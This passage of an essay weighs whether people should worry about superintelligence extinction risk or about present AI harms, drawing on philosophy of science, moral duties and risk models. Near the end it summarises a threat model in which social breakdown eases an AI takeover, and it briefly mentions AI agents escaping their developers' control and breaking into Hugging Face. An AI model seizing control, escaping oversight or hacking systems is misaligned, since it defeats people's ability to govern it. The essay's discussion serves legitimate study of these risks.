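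An obvious objection to a low bar is that if a bad enough outcome justifies concern at any probability, anyone can block any project by imagining a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging," after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger talks a victim into handing over a wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. Price calls the objection reasonable and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI, where the probabilities that people claim are "very far from tiny."

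*Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* makes the same distinction with numbers. It is odd to base a decision on a chance of one in a hundred billion billion, however large the prize, but it is not odd to try to reduce a risk of one in ten or one in a hundred. Many researchers put the danger from AI in that range. In one survey, 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or severe disempowerment, according to International Business Times' *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*.

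This answers people who accept such estimates, but not those who think the estimates have no basis. Hinton, for instance, has said that his figure is a gut feeling. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that our evidence is usually too coarse to give very unlikely outcomes a definite probability, and that it is sometimes reasonable to treat them as having no chance. A skeptic could apply this argument to superintelligence, but would first have to show that it is very unlikely, and a gut feeling that the risk is near zero is no better grounded than one that it is 10%.

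### Why Yudkowsky and Soares speak bluntly

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. He puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 50%, and International Business Times reports that he stopped paying into his retirement savings about ten years ago. Some people who share his fear prefer to talk publicly about lost jobs or terrorists using chatbots, because these worries sound less strange. Soares gives four reasons against this approach in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*

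Soares's first reason for not starting with more familiar dangers is that it isn't honest, and people notice, because arguments about a problem the speaker thinks is secondary tend to sound slightly off. He also thinks it is probably unnecessary. He describes a dinner at which people concerned about AI brought up terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about a superintelligence that might arrive within three years and wipe out humanity. Soares adds that laws against deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, and that there may not be time to persuade the public gradually.

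These are reasons for people who already fear superintelligence to say so, but they don't give everyone else a reason to fear it. Soares grants that job loss and bioterrorism are real problems in their own right. His point about honesty also applies to his critics. Someone who thinks biased policing is the worst thing about AI should say that rather than pretend to worry about extinction.

There is little evidence that bluntness works, as Soares partly admits in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He had urged the drafters of SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks that Newsom vetoed, to be much more explicit about extinction. One of them concluded from the veto that the bill was already slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite lesson, because he thought politicians had taken the bill for ordinary regulation of a new industry. Nobody who expected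 everyone to die, he reasoned, would ask companies for annual safety reports. He conceded that the episode fitted both explanations.

His better evidence is the book's reception. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals before publication. Five praised the book strongly, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. But the sample is very small, and most of the elected officials they approached declined to comment.

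### What 80,000 Hours gave up

80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that grew out of the effective altruism movement, has acted on the belief that advanced AI should come first. It had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, while also advising on many others. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a wide range of tasks. It thought that companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, that few people were working on the risks, and that there was still time to influence the outcome before laws and norms became fixed.

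The organization said it would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI and would probably publish no new articles on subjects that had no bearing on AGI. It acknowledged that these areas would be "more neglected" as a result. Listing jobs in other fields hardly interfered with its search for AI jobs, but its writers had to give up an article about AGI for each one they wrote on another subject.

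In this case, attention to advanced AI did take resources from other problems. But this gives only limited support to the distraction argument, because the organization was mainly cutting back on causes such as nuclear security and on building the effective altruism community, not on work against biased or abusive AI.

Even after its decision, 80,000 Hours did not think that everyone who wants to do as much good as possible should work on AI. It called the decision a bet that might fail, and said that people differ in their circumstances and in what they are suited to. It hoped that others would start organizations to advise on the careers it was leaving behind, and its plan made more sense if other people kept working on other things.

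### Ethics as the distraction

Yudkowsky has made the reverse of the distraction argument. A computer scientist at Cornell wrote approvingly that the field was starting to think about bad outcomes, and mentioned a university course on the social and ethical challenges of AI. Yudkowsky replied that he expected "ethical" discussion to do more harm than good, as "a cheap, easy, attention-grabbing distraction" from the technical work that would decide whether things turned out well. *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics*, a forum post from 2019 or earlier, records the exchange.

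Yudkowsky compared AI to a bridge. He wrote that the ethics of building one is obvious, which is to keep it from falling down and killing people, and that the difficulty is knowing how. In Gebru's example of a collapsed bridge, the builders are also responsible, but Gebru wants the public to hold them to account, while Yudkowsky wants them to concentrate on engineering.

The post explains his view by imagining an AI that must make two strawberries identical down to their cells, without causing anything strange or disruptive. He argues that if developers needed a complete theory of ethics to do this safely, they would have made a terrible design mistake, so nearly all the effort should go into the technical problem.

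Yudkowsky's view is not an exact mirror image of what critics like Gebru say, because, as one commenter pointed out, he meant discussion of the ethics of AGI, not of the narrower systems already in use. The same commenter still suspected that people bring up the ethics of current systems to derail conversations about extinction. Another thought that such discussions might help by making academics more willing to consider the technical problems too.

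Others have made the reversed charge more directly. *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, whose title is the complaint it sets out to rebut, suggests replying that the complaint is itself a distraction from possible extinction. Its better suggestion is to reply that laws already exist for current harms, while few rules deal with threats of extinction. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky now thinks a binding global shutdown is the only policy that could work and regards even talk of "safe labs" as a distraction from it, a standard by which much of AI safety research is a distraction too.

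The reversed charge has the same weakness as the original, since Yudkowsky offered a forecast but no evidence that ethics courses had drawn anyone away from technical work. It is also much less common. Häggström found little of it on the safety side beyond an occasional snide remark from Yudkowsky and Hinton's statement that superintelligence is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Hinton added that bias and discrimination were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently." Häggström accuses Gebru and her co-author Émile Torres of cutting that part when they quoted Hinton.

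### Must each person worry?

Price's rule supports the conclusions that somebody has to keep watch for the danger and that anyone who dismisses it needs very strong grounds, but neither requires everyone to keep watch. Before the *Challenger* launch, the duty to worry about the O-ring seals fell on the engineers who understood them and the managers who could delay the flight, not on NASA's accountants.

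Price does spread the responsibility more widely for AI. NASA and Thiokol had people whose job was to weigh the engineers' warnings, but no institution had that job for AI when he wrote. Until one does, he says, the responsibility falls on the institutions and people who can influence the discussion. That includes scientific journals, national academies and presumably well-known economists with a newspaper column, but not obviously a lawyer whose client was arrested after a false face match. Price mainly asks influential people not to dismiss the danger, which is close to what Alexander asked of Acemoglu.

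Price recommends a community that includes people concerned with immediate risks and people concerned with later ones, rather than one in which everyone works on the same thing. He calls the recent polarization between the two groups a "wholly unnecessary distraction."

MIRI's *Take Action* offers a better argument for making demands on each person when it warns readers about the bystander effect. In an emergency, everyone in a crowd may assume that someone else has called for help, so nobody does. The same could happen with superintelligence if everyone leaves it to specialists and there are too few of them. MIRI therefore tells people not to assume that others are handling the problem until they can see this for themselves.

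But someone can check whether others are handling a problem without making it a life's work. MIRI mostly asks its readers to learn more and start conversations, because politicians respond to voters and would need broad support to shut down dangerous projects. It says everyone has a *right* to weigh in, which is weaker than saying everyone has a duty to. A nurse who reads about the subject for an evening and then votes for a candidate who supports a treaty has done much of what MIRI wants, and can go on worrying mainly about patients. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, written by an activist, likewise predicts that averting the danger will take many people doing a small part each, and says it is delusional to feel that one must fix it alone.

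The answer also depends on how likely the catastrophe is. If Soares is right that extinction within a decade is more likely than not, far more people should change what they are doing than if the chance is one in a thousand. Even then, hospitals would need nurses, and people wrongly arrested would need lawyers. But someone who accepted those odds, had skills that would help and was in a position to use them would need a better reason not to help than a lack of interest.

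## The view that concern can be divided

A person can think that superintelligence is the worst danger humanity faces and still be glad that other people work on wrongful arrests. Alexander argued that superintelligence is a separate problem, but that alone doesn't show that anyone may leave it to others. The case for dividing concern rests on three further ideas. First, the next person to join a crowded problem usually does less good than the one before. Second, a group of researchers can be more likely to succeed if some try the method that looks less promising. Third, people with a duty to help others are usually free to choose, within limits, whom they help.

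### Diminishing returns

Suppose 1,000 people are willing to work on two problems, and the first matters nine times as much as the second. Some of them may still do more good working on the second, because the first people to work on a problem usually take the easiest and most useful tasks, and those who join later achieve less. A common model of this is logarithmic returns, in which every doubling of the workforce produces the same progress. Going from one person to two then helps as much as going from 500 to 1,000.

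Suppose each doubling of the number of people working on a problem is worth nine points for the first problem and one point for the second, and that 999 people start on the first and one on the second. If 99 people switch, the first problem loses about 1.4 points, because a drop from 999 to 900 is a small fraction of a doubling. The second gains about 6.6 points, because growing from one person to 100 takes more than six doublings.

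The best split is 900 to 100. With logarithmic returns, the good that one more person does is proportional to the problem's weight divided by the number of people already there. At 900 to 100, this ratio is the same for both problems (9/900 = 1/100), so nobody could do more good by switching. For any weights, people should divide in the same ratio as the weights.

An individual who knows where everyone else is working can use the same rule. If 990 people were working on the first problem and ten on the second, a newcomer would do about 11 times as much good on the second, although it matters less. If the numbers were reversed, the newcomer would do almost 900 times as much good on the first. So anyone who uses diminishing returns to defend working on present harms needs some idea of how many people are working on superintelligence.

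Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that returns are roughly logarithmic in any area with many unrelated problems, such as a research field. For example, the United States has approved new drugs at a fairly steady rate while the resources spent on finding them grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce that pattern, though he grants that other causes may contribute. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, the foundation Open Philanthropy also tends to think of the returns to its grants as logarithmic.

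But the split of 900 to 100 depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt expects his rule to fail at the very start of a field, when returns may be higher, and cites a count of leading contributors that found a square-root relationship in young fields. With square-root returns, people should divide in proportion to the squares of the weights, so weights of nine to one give a split of about 988 to 12. In 2021 Open Philanthropy modeled the returns of GiveWell, which recommends charities, with a curve that flattens even more slowly. On that curve, the second problem would get about three people.

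Dividing effort can also be a mistake whatever the weights. *Increasing returns to effort are common*, a memo from the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, gives the example of a winner-takes-all competition, in which extra effort helps most when someone is already trying hard. If it takes 1,000 campaigners to win a treaty and 900 would win nothing, all 1,000 should campaign for it or none should.

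The most serious objection is that the weights may be so unequal that almost nobody should work on the smaller problem. Even with logarithmic returns, that problem gets ten people out of a thousand if the weights are 99 to 1, one person if they are 999 to 1, and effectively nobody if they are 10,000 to 1. Such ratios are easy to reach. A 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, which is 10,000 times the toll of a present harm that kills 8,000 people. Counting future generations makes the ratio far larger. A bigger workforce helps a little, since 10,000 to 1 would still leave about 1,000 people out of ten million for the smaller problem. But someone who accepts such weights can't use diminishing returns to defend a world in which most people ignore superintelligence.

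One reply is that the weights should measure how much good extra effort would do rather than how bad each problem is. Suppose that doubling the work on wrongful arrests would prevent a tenth of them, while doubling the work on superintelligence would cut the risk of extinction by only a thousandth of its current level. The ratio then falls from 10,000:1 to 100:1, and the smaller problem gets about ten of the 1,000 people. Nobody knows the real figures, which could also raise the ratio.

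The weights should also change with the evidence. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, a forum post written for people in the field, describes a researcher who was fairly sure that the problem of aligning AI with human values would solve itself. Colleagues replied that he should keep working for the sake of the remaining 1% chance. The post concedes that "1% of huge is huge," but points out that his top priority had become perhaps 100 times less important, and that this should make a difference. In the example above, if the ratio fell from 900:1 to 9:1, the second problem's share would rise from one person to 100. A commenter pointed out, though, that the researcher's optimism about alignment is a minority opinion.

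### Differences in skill and motive

Unlike the 1,000 people in the example, real people are not interchangeable. A group gets more done if each member does the work they are better at relative to the others, even if one member is better at everything. Economists call this comparative advantage.

Suppose an engineer could do ten units of useful work a year on superintelligence or five on biased software, and a lawyer could do one or four. If a unit of work on superintelligence is worth three times as much, the engineer should work on superintelligence, which is worth 30 rather than 5. The lawyer should work on biased software, which is worth 4 rather than 3, even though the engineer is better at both. Large weights defeat this argument too. If the multiple were 100, the lawyer should switch despite being bad at work on superintelligence, and with a large enough multiple, so should anyone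 who could contribute to it at all.

People also differ in what they care about. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) observed that people who care mainly about social justice are more likely to work on algorithmic bias, while those who care mainly about the long-term future are more likely to work on superintelligence. If so, few people are choosing between the two, and neither field loses much because the other exists. Krakovna, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wrote that she would be very happy if the media stopped writing about superintelligence altogether and covered the safety and ethics of existing systems. She wanted people to work on superintelligence but saw no need for the public to worry about it.

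Motives are a weaker basis than skills for dividing concern, because they can change, and 80,000 Hours exists partly to change them. Even if everyone follows a sincere interest, the resulting split may be far from the best one, since people's interests have no particular connection to where one more person would do the most good.

### Why a research community should hedge its bets

Philosophers of science have studied a similar question about how to divide research among competing theories. In the 1770s almost every chemist in Europe believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to release, but by 1804 chemists had abandoned it. Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined that the evidence shifted from 51–49 in favor of phlogiston to 49–51 against it at noon one day in 1787. If every chemist always worked on the better-supported theory, the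 whole profession would have switched theories that day. Anyone in charge of chemistry would have wanted some chemists working on each theory while the evidence was so evenly balanced.

Kitcher then built a model around an invented case in which many chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study it with X-ray crystallography or guess and build toy models. They all agree that crystallography is more likely to work, so each chooses it. Kitcher writes that they "are still working on the problem" because only the toy models would have given the answer.

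In the simplest version, a method with n workers has a chance of success of p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance it would have with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed. If there are N chemists in all, the best number to put on the first method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

and the community should divide whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN.

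Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are 100 chemists, crystallography has a p of 60%, model building has a p of 30%, and k is 0.1. If everyone uses crystallography, the chance of finding the structure is 60%. If 53 people use it and 47 build models, the chance rises to 89%. The other 47 would have added only about 0.3 percentage points to crystallography's chance of success, because extra chemists soon make little difference. So nearly half of the chemists should build models, even though that method is only half as promising.

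Kitcher also gives a real example from the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could be strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Their work benefited geology, since the continents do move.

A community still needs some way to get people to work on the less likely method, and Kitcher found that selfishness could provide it. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being that person. A chemist using a crowded method can then improve their odds by switching to a less crowded one. With the numbers above, prize seekers would end up as 68 crystallographers and 32 model builders, and the chance of success would still be almost 89%. This can fail if a method needs a critical mass of workers,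 because the first person to switch gains nothing. Laboratory directors can then help by moving a whole team at once.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used similar reasoning to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. He argued that this priority rule is especially good at dividing researchers among programs in useful proportions when a second success would add little to the first. According to Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, the rule draws more people to the promising programs than a scheme that rewards every program for its expected benefit, because it rewards only the winners.

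These results depend on researchers knowing what everyone else is doing. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011), Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 scientists choosing between two equally valuable projects, one of which needed more people to succeed. The scientists earned credit according to how much they improved their project's chances. They divided well when they could all see one another's choices. When they could see fewer colleagues' choices, more of them chose the easier project, and eventually nobody worked on the harder one. AI researchers may be in a similar position, since they mostly collaborate within their own community.

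Rewards can also leave necessary work undone. Romero argues that giving credit for being first discourages scientists from repeating one another's experiments. One group that tried to replicate published psychology findings succeeded with only about 39% of them, and the biotechnology company Amgen reproduced only 11% of 53 landmark cancer studies. Scientists had divided themselves among new discoveries without enough of them checking earlier results.

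### What the models leave out

The comparison with superintelligence has a more basic problem, because Kitcher's chemists all want the same thing. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, point out that his model and Strevens's fit races toward a single goal, such as finding the structure of DNA, better than they fit most research. Once somebody finds the structure, it doesn't matter that the other method failed. But the police would still be using the same faulty software even if somebody found a perfect method for controlling superintelligence. Kitcher recognized that communities must also divide people between fields, and between science and other aims, but he left that problem for later.

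The model fits better within a single problem. People who fear superintelligence disagree about whether engineers can make it safe or only a treaty can stop it, and a community in that position should try both approaches. Yudkowsky insists that a global shutdown is the only policy worth pursuing, which makes sense only if he is right that the alternatives have almost no chance of working.

Weisberg and Muldoon designed a different simulation, for research without a single end point, in which scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches. Mavericks, who avoided approaches that others had already tried, did much better than followers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* considers the criticisms of this result convincing, but notes that modified versions of the simulation also found a benefit from diversity. These findings give some support for variety in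 research generally, but they still don't show how many people should work on each kind of AI risk.

These models also justify dividing up work, but not beliefs. Kitcher's chemists all agree that crystallography is more promising, but some of them should build toy models anyway. Similarly, a researcher can believe that superintelligence is the larger danger and keep auditing police software. Someone else can think that extinction is very unlikely and still study how to prevent it.

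Kitcher considered whether separating what scientists believe from what they work on would resolve his puzzle. He thought it would not for an isolated scientist, because someone who only wants to hold true beliefs has no reason to spend years on a theory that is probably false. Working on such a theory is reasonable only for someone who cares about what the whole community learns.

Differences in belief can help a community too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in models of how scientists influence one another, good inquiry requires them to disagree for a while, since otherwise they may all settle on the wrong answer too early. This is a reason for others to tolerate a stubborn minority, but it isn't evidence that the minority is right. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible therefore needs grounds other than the usefulness of having skeptics.

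### Freedom to choose whom to help

The argument from diminishing returns and Kitcher's model both assume that people should go where they do the most good. Many moral philosophers think people have more freedom than that. They distinguish perfect duties, which specify exactly what a person must do, from imperfect ones, which leave some choice. In *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence*, Schroeder's example of a perfect duty is repaying a loan, because the borrower owes a precise sum to a specific lender. Charity is an imperfect duty. Most people think they must give something to those in need, but that they may choose between Oxfam and the Red Cross and need not give as much as they can. Schroeder suggests, though, that giving 1% of one's income is too little.

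If work on AI risks is like charity, a person who spends a career preventing wrongful arrests has done nothing wrong by leaving superintelligence to others. This defense doesn't require the two problems to be about equally important, so it might hold even if superintelligence is 10,000 times as important, a ratio at which the argument from diminishing returns fails.

The philosopher Peter Singer rejected this much freedom in 1972. He argued that a passerby ought to save a child drowning in a pond, even if it takes a considerable sacrifice, and he drew a general principle from this example. *Moral limits on the demands of beneficence?* states the principle as a duty to prevent any significant harm if one can do so "without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance." Noggle (2009), in *Give Till It Hurts?*, quotes the consequence that people must keep giving until a further gift would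 cause them or their dependents as much suffering as it relieved. On this principle, someone whose work could greatly reduce the risk of extinction would usually have to do it. Noggle uses imperfect duties to defend a more moderate answer.

Even people who find Singer too demanding tend to agree that the freedom not to help has limits. Schroeder describes a case where Megan and Nick pass a pond in which two children are drowning. Megan saves one, and Nick keeps walking. Some philosophers hold that each person owes only a fair share of the help. That view would allow Megan, having done her share, to leave the second child to drown, which Schroeder thinks is plainly wrong.

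He explains the case by treating the duty to help as belonging to a group. A group that must do something needs a plan, and a back-up plan in case some members don't do their part. After Nick leaves, the only reasonable back-up plan is for Megan to save the second child, so she must do it even though nobody has discussed it. But a famine allows several back-up plans. If voluntary donations fall short, a society could raise taxes, pressure those who gave nothing, or ask donors to give more. Until it has chosen among these plans, no particular person has a duty to give away every spare dollar.

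For most people, superintelligence is more like the famine than the pond. A government could fund research on control, require companies to pay for it, or stop companies from building the technology. Some of those plans would require nothing of a nurse beyond paying taxes and voting. But an engineer who is the only person to notice that a system has escaped its restrictions is in Megan's position, and is not free to leave the problem to other people.

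The size of the danger also matters. Someone with a boat who can reach either a lone swimmer or a sinking ferry with 200 people aboard probably has no right to choose the swimmer out of personal preference. But if ten boats are already at the ferry and one more would make no difference, the swimmer is the better choice. A very large danger therefore restricts people's freedom most when it is neglected and they could do something about it. Unlike the person with the boat, most people don't know that they could make a difference to superintelligence, and this is the best remaining reason to leave them free to choose.

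Schroeder acknowledges that he does not prove that groups have such duties. If people's need alone creates a duty to help, individuals have that duty too, and Singer's heavy demands apply again. Schroeder's account works better if the duty comes from having caused the harm or failed to prevent it. For superintelligence, the duty would then belong first to the companies trying to build it and the governments that let them. Someone who works on something else would have only a small share.

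### What the view asks of those who hold it

People who rely on this division shouldn't disparage the work of those on the other side. Romero notes that scientists work mainly for the respect of their peers, so ridicule penalizes them. In Kitcher's model the community succeeds because some people are willing to work on the method that looks worse, and fewer will do so if their colleagues treat them as fools. Krakovna complains about "status contests like 'my issue is better than yours'" and thinks that people who care about current systems and people who care about future ones are natural allies. The post about the researcher who had become optimistic shows that there is also social pressure within AI safety, where people may find it hard to step back from the work without seeming to abandon the cause.

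This view allows criticism. A skeptic may argue that the chance of extinction is close to zero, since that is an argument about the weights. Critics may also present evidence that one kind of work is damaging another, because the case for leaving people alone depends on their doing little harm to each other's causes. But the view rules out telling people to stop, as Acemoglu did, without giving reasons to think their problem isn't real. Yudkowsky's remark about AI ethics broke the same rule.

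The view also requires that every serious risk have someone watching it. This means that some people have the time and knowledge to notice that a danger is growing, and the standing to be heard when they say so. This minimum can be far below the best division of people among risks. One person studying superintelligence might satisfy it even when 900 people should be working on the problem.

People who leave a danger to others should therefore have some reason to think that others are working on it. In Muldoon and Weisberg's simulation, the harder project lost all its workers because each scientist saw too few colleagues to tell how crowded the easier one was. Public counts of the people and money devoted to each risk would make that mistake less likely. The condition also helps keep present harms from being neglected. Anyone who shares the priorities of 80,000 Hours, for instance, has reason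 to check whether other organizations now advise on the careers it dropped.

Someone who finds a gap does not always have to fill it personally. Schroeder imagines three musicians who promise to paint a friend's house. One falls ill, and the other two each paint a third of the house and tell the friend they have done their share. The friend can fairly answer that the group still owes him a painted house. The same applies to a society that leaves a serious risk unattended, and Schroeder thinks its members then have a duty to get the work organized by voting, lobbying or protesting. A lawyer who learns that nobody is watching for signs that people are losing control of AI can keep practicing law, but should help make sure somebody takes the job.

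## The view that the concerns belong together

Some researchers think it is a mistake to separate superintelligence from present harms, because each affects the other. AI that floods an election with disinformation today may weaken the institutions that would have to control a superintelligence later. If so, specialists who each watch one danger may miss how the two combine, and Alexander was too quick to treat superintelligence as a separate problem.

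People who hold this view want both sides to stay involved. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch says in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes current, medium-term and long-term risks seriously. It objects only when superintelligence gets outsized attention while existing models urgently need rules.

### Decisions that are hard to reverse

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the split between the two camps a mistake. Their main reason is path dependence, the tendency of early choices to limit later ones. For example, a country that lets companies check their own hiring software may find it hard to demand outside inspection of far more powerful systems later, because the companies will have built their businesses around the old rules. Research habits and working relationships can persist in the same way. So people who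 fear superintelligence have a reason to care how governments and companies handle today's AI.

In the other direction, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh thought people working on current problems could benefit from the long-term camp's forecasting and contingency planning. This connection is weaker, because it gives someone who studies wrongful arrests a reason to read forecasts but little reason to worry about superintelligence.

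Bristow and colleagues see path dependence as common ground, since both camps fear that flaws built into the technology now will be harder to remove later. The argument has become more relevant since 2019. When superintelligence seemed decades away, governments could expect to rewrite their rules many times before it arrived. If it could arrive within ten years, some of the rules they write for current systems will still be in force. But path dependence is no help in identifying which of today's decisions matter. A rule about copyright in training data might last fifty years and make no difference to whether people can control a superintelligence.

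### Four distinctions behind two labels

People who contrast "near-term" and "long-term" AI issues often mean several things at once. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, separate four of them:

- Capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects far into the future.
- Certainty: whether to study problems that researchers understand fairly well or more speculative ones.
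- Extremity: whether to study harms of every size or mainly the very large ones.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and an issue can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. Applications that collect huge amounts of personal data use existing technology but may permanently change what people expect of privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone also ask whether injustices caused by today's algorithms could make inequality irreversible. Such questions are easy to overlook when one community studies the immediate effects of current AI and the other studies the lasting effects of advanced AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone say most of their work falls between these two areas, because few others work there.

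The two labels also lead people to mistake what they disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on it coming soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two sides actually disagreed about how important the risk was and whether anyone could do useful work on it yet. Andrew Ng had expressed doubt that such work would be useful yet by comparing worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. That comparison is less convincing now that researchers can study AI agents that have escaped their developers' control.

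This analysis supports only part of the view that the concerns belong together. It shows that the usual boundary is badly placed and causes some questions to be neglected, but it doesn't show that everything on both sides is one problem. Prunkl and Whittlestone expect some disagreements to remain even once everyone speaks precisely. For instance, someone who believes in helping the worst-off first will probably work on social justice however extreme the other risks are.

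### A catastrophe built from smaller harms

In a stronger version of the view, present harms could themselves add up to an existential catastrophe. Most writers on existential risk have imagined a single event, and Toby Ord says a true existential catastrophe must be one decisive moment. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis. The standard example is a superintelligence that is told to make paperclips and destroys humanity to get more material. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

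Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made reasonable public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals launch attacks from hacked household devices such as refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people so divided and distrustful that governments can't restore order or cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

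No superintelligence appears in this story. The cyberattack is devastating mainly because of what came before it, and a society with stable markets and trusted institutions might have recovered from the same attack.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic also supports the objection, since most economies recovered and the connections that spread the virus also helped spread vaccines. Her scenario requires a permanent collapse, and she gives little reason to think survivors could never rebuild.

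Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions, let alone predict the result. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is an advantage of the hypothesis, because it gives people reason to look for early warnings and critical thresholds that the paperclip story leaves out. But she does not say where those thresholds are, and she leaves testing the idea to future simulations. For now the scenario shows that a gradual catastrophe is conceivable but not how likely it is, a weakness the paperclip story shares.

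Kasirzadeh concludes that treating social and existential risks as separate is unsound, and that the way social harms compound deserves as much study as superintelligence. But she accepts that not all social harms could contribute to an existential catastrophe. Mass surveillance plausibly could, but it is much harder to see how training a model on an illustrator's drawings without permission would bring civilization closer to collapse.

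### From lost jobs to an AI takeover

Kasirzadeh offers the accumulative path as an alternative to a takeover by superintelligence. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that gradual harms could also make a takeover easier. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. The model consists of three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will interact so that their total is much greater than the sum of the separate harms, and the total will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Bales aims to show only that these claims are plausible enough to investigate, not to prove them. He notes that NASA studies how a mission might fail without first proving that it will.

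In this model, the harms interact mainly by damaging society's ability to respond. Inequality may cause unrest that weakens governments, and repeated emergencies may use up the money and people needed to handle the next one. Rich people may buy protection from the damage and lose interest in preventing it. Disinformation may stop the public from agreeing on what has gone wrong.

One chain of causes in the model runs from lost jobs to a takeover:

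1. Companies use AI for work that people used to do. Wages fall or unemployment rises, and more of the income goes to whoever owns the AI systems and robots.
2. As inequality grows, more people try to join the elite, both to escape relative poverty and to get a share of its power. Many fail, and some of them try to overthrow the existing elite with the support of a resentful public.
3. The conflict weakens the government, which then copes badly with other harms from AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals.
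4. A weak government also struggles to restrain the companies and people with the best AI, for example by breaking up monopolies, so they gain still more power.
5. These powerful people and companies give their AI systems a great deal of authority. A system that tried to seize control would start with much of what it needed, and would face a society too disorganized to stop it.

Some of these steps have better support than others. Economists disagree about the first, because AI may create new jobs as well as destroy old ones. Bales accepts this but notes that unemployment could still rise for a while as workers learn new skills. The second step relies on historical accounts by Peter Turchin and by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Acemoglu told readers to stop worrying about evil superintelligence, but his work here supports an argument about how AI might take over the world. For the third, Bales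 cites the pandemic, which at its worst left British hospitals with little spare capacity. The fifth is the most speculative. Its historical parallel is the idea that the Spanish conquered South America more easily than North America because power was more concentrated in the south, so one successful strike captured a lot of it.

A chain of five steps can easily fail at one of them. If each step had a 50% chance of happening once the previous one had, all five would happen about 3% of the time. That is still a high probability for an existential catastrophe, and the model does not depend on one chain. Two of its endings don't require a takeover. In one, dictators or monopolies hold on to extreme power for so long that humanity loses any chance of a better future. In the other, people gradually hand most decisions to AI systems, because anyone who refuses loses out to competitors, and later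 find that they can't take control back.

The model is deliberately one-sided, since Bales leaves out ways AI could help, such as improving defenses against cyberattacks. Bales also concedes that harms can sometimes reduce one another. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents later harm. The alarm of 2026 had some of this effect, as more American lawmakers began to talk seriously about regulating AI.

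Bales also assumes that change will be slow enough for people to keep up with, at least at first, and that AI agents won't pursue their goals as relentlessly as the paperclip maker does. Someone who agrees with Coxon that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade will doubt both assumptions. A few years is little time for inequality to bring down a government. So people who are most afraid of superintelligence have less reason than others to think that present harms would lead to the catastrophe.

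On the other hand, part of the model now looks less speculative. Language models' hacking abilities were still rudimentary when Bales finished the paper in February 2025, but seventeen months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### What follows if the harms interact

Richards and colleagues claimed that fixing today's AI also makes extinction less likely, but they did not show how a privacy law, for example, could restrain a superintelligence. Bales's model suggests that such a law could help by limiting surveillance, which would make it harder for a ruler to build up the kind of power that an AI system could later seize.

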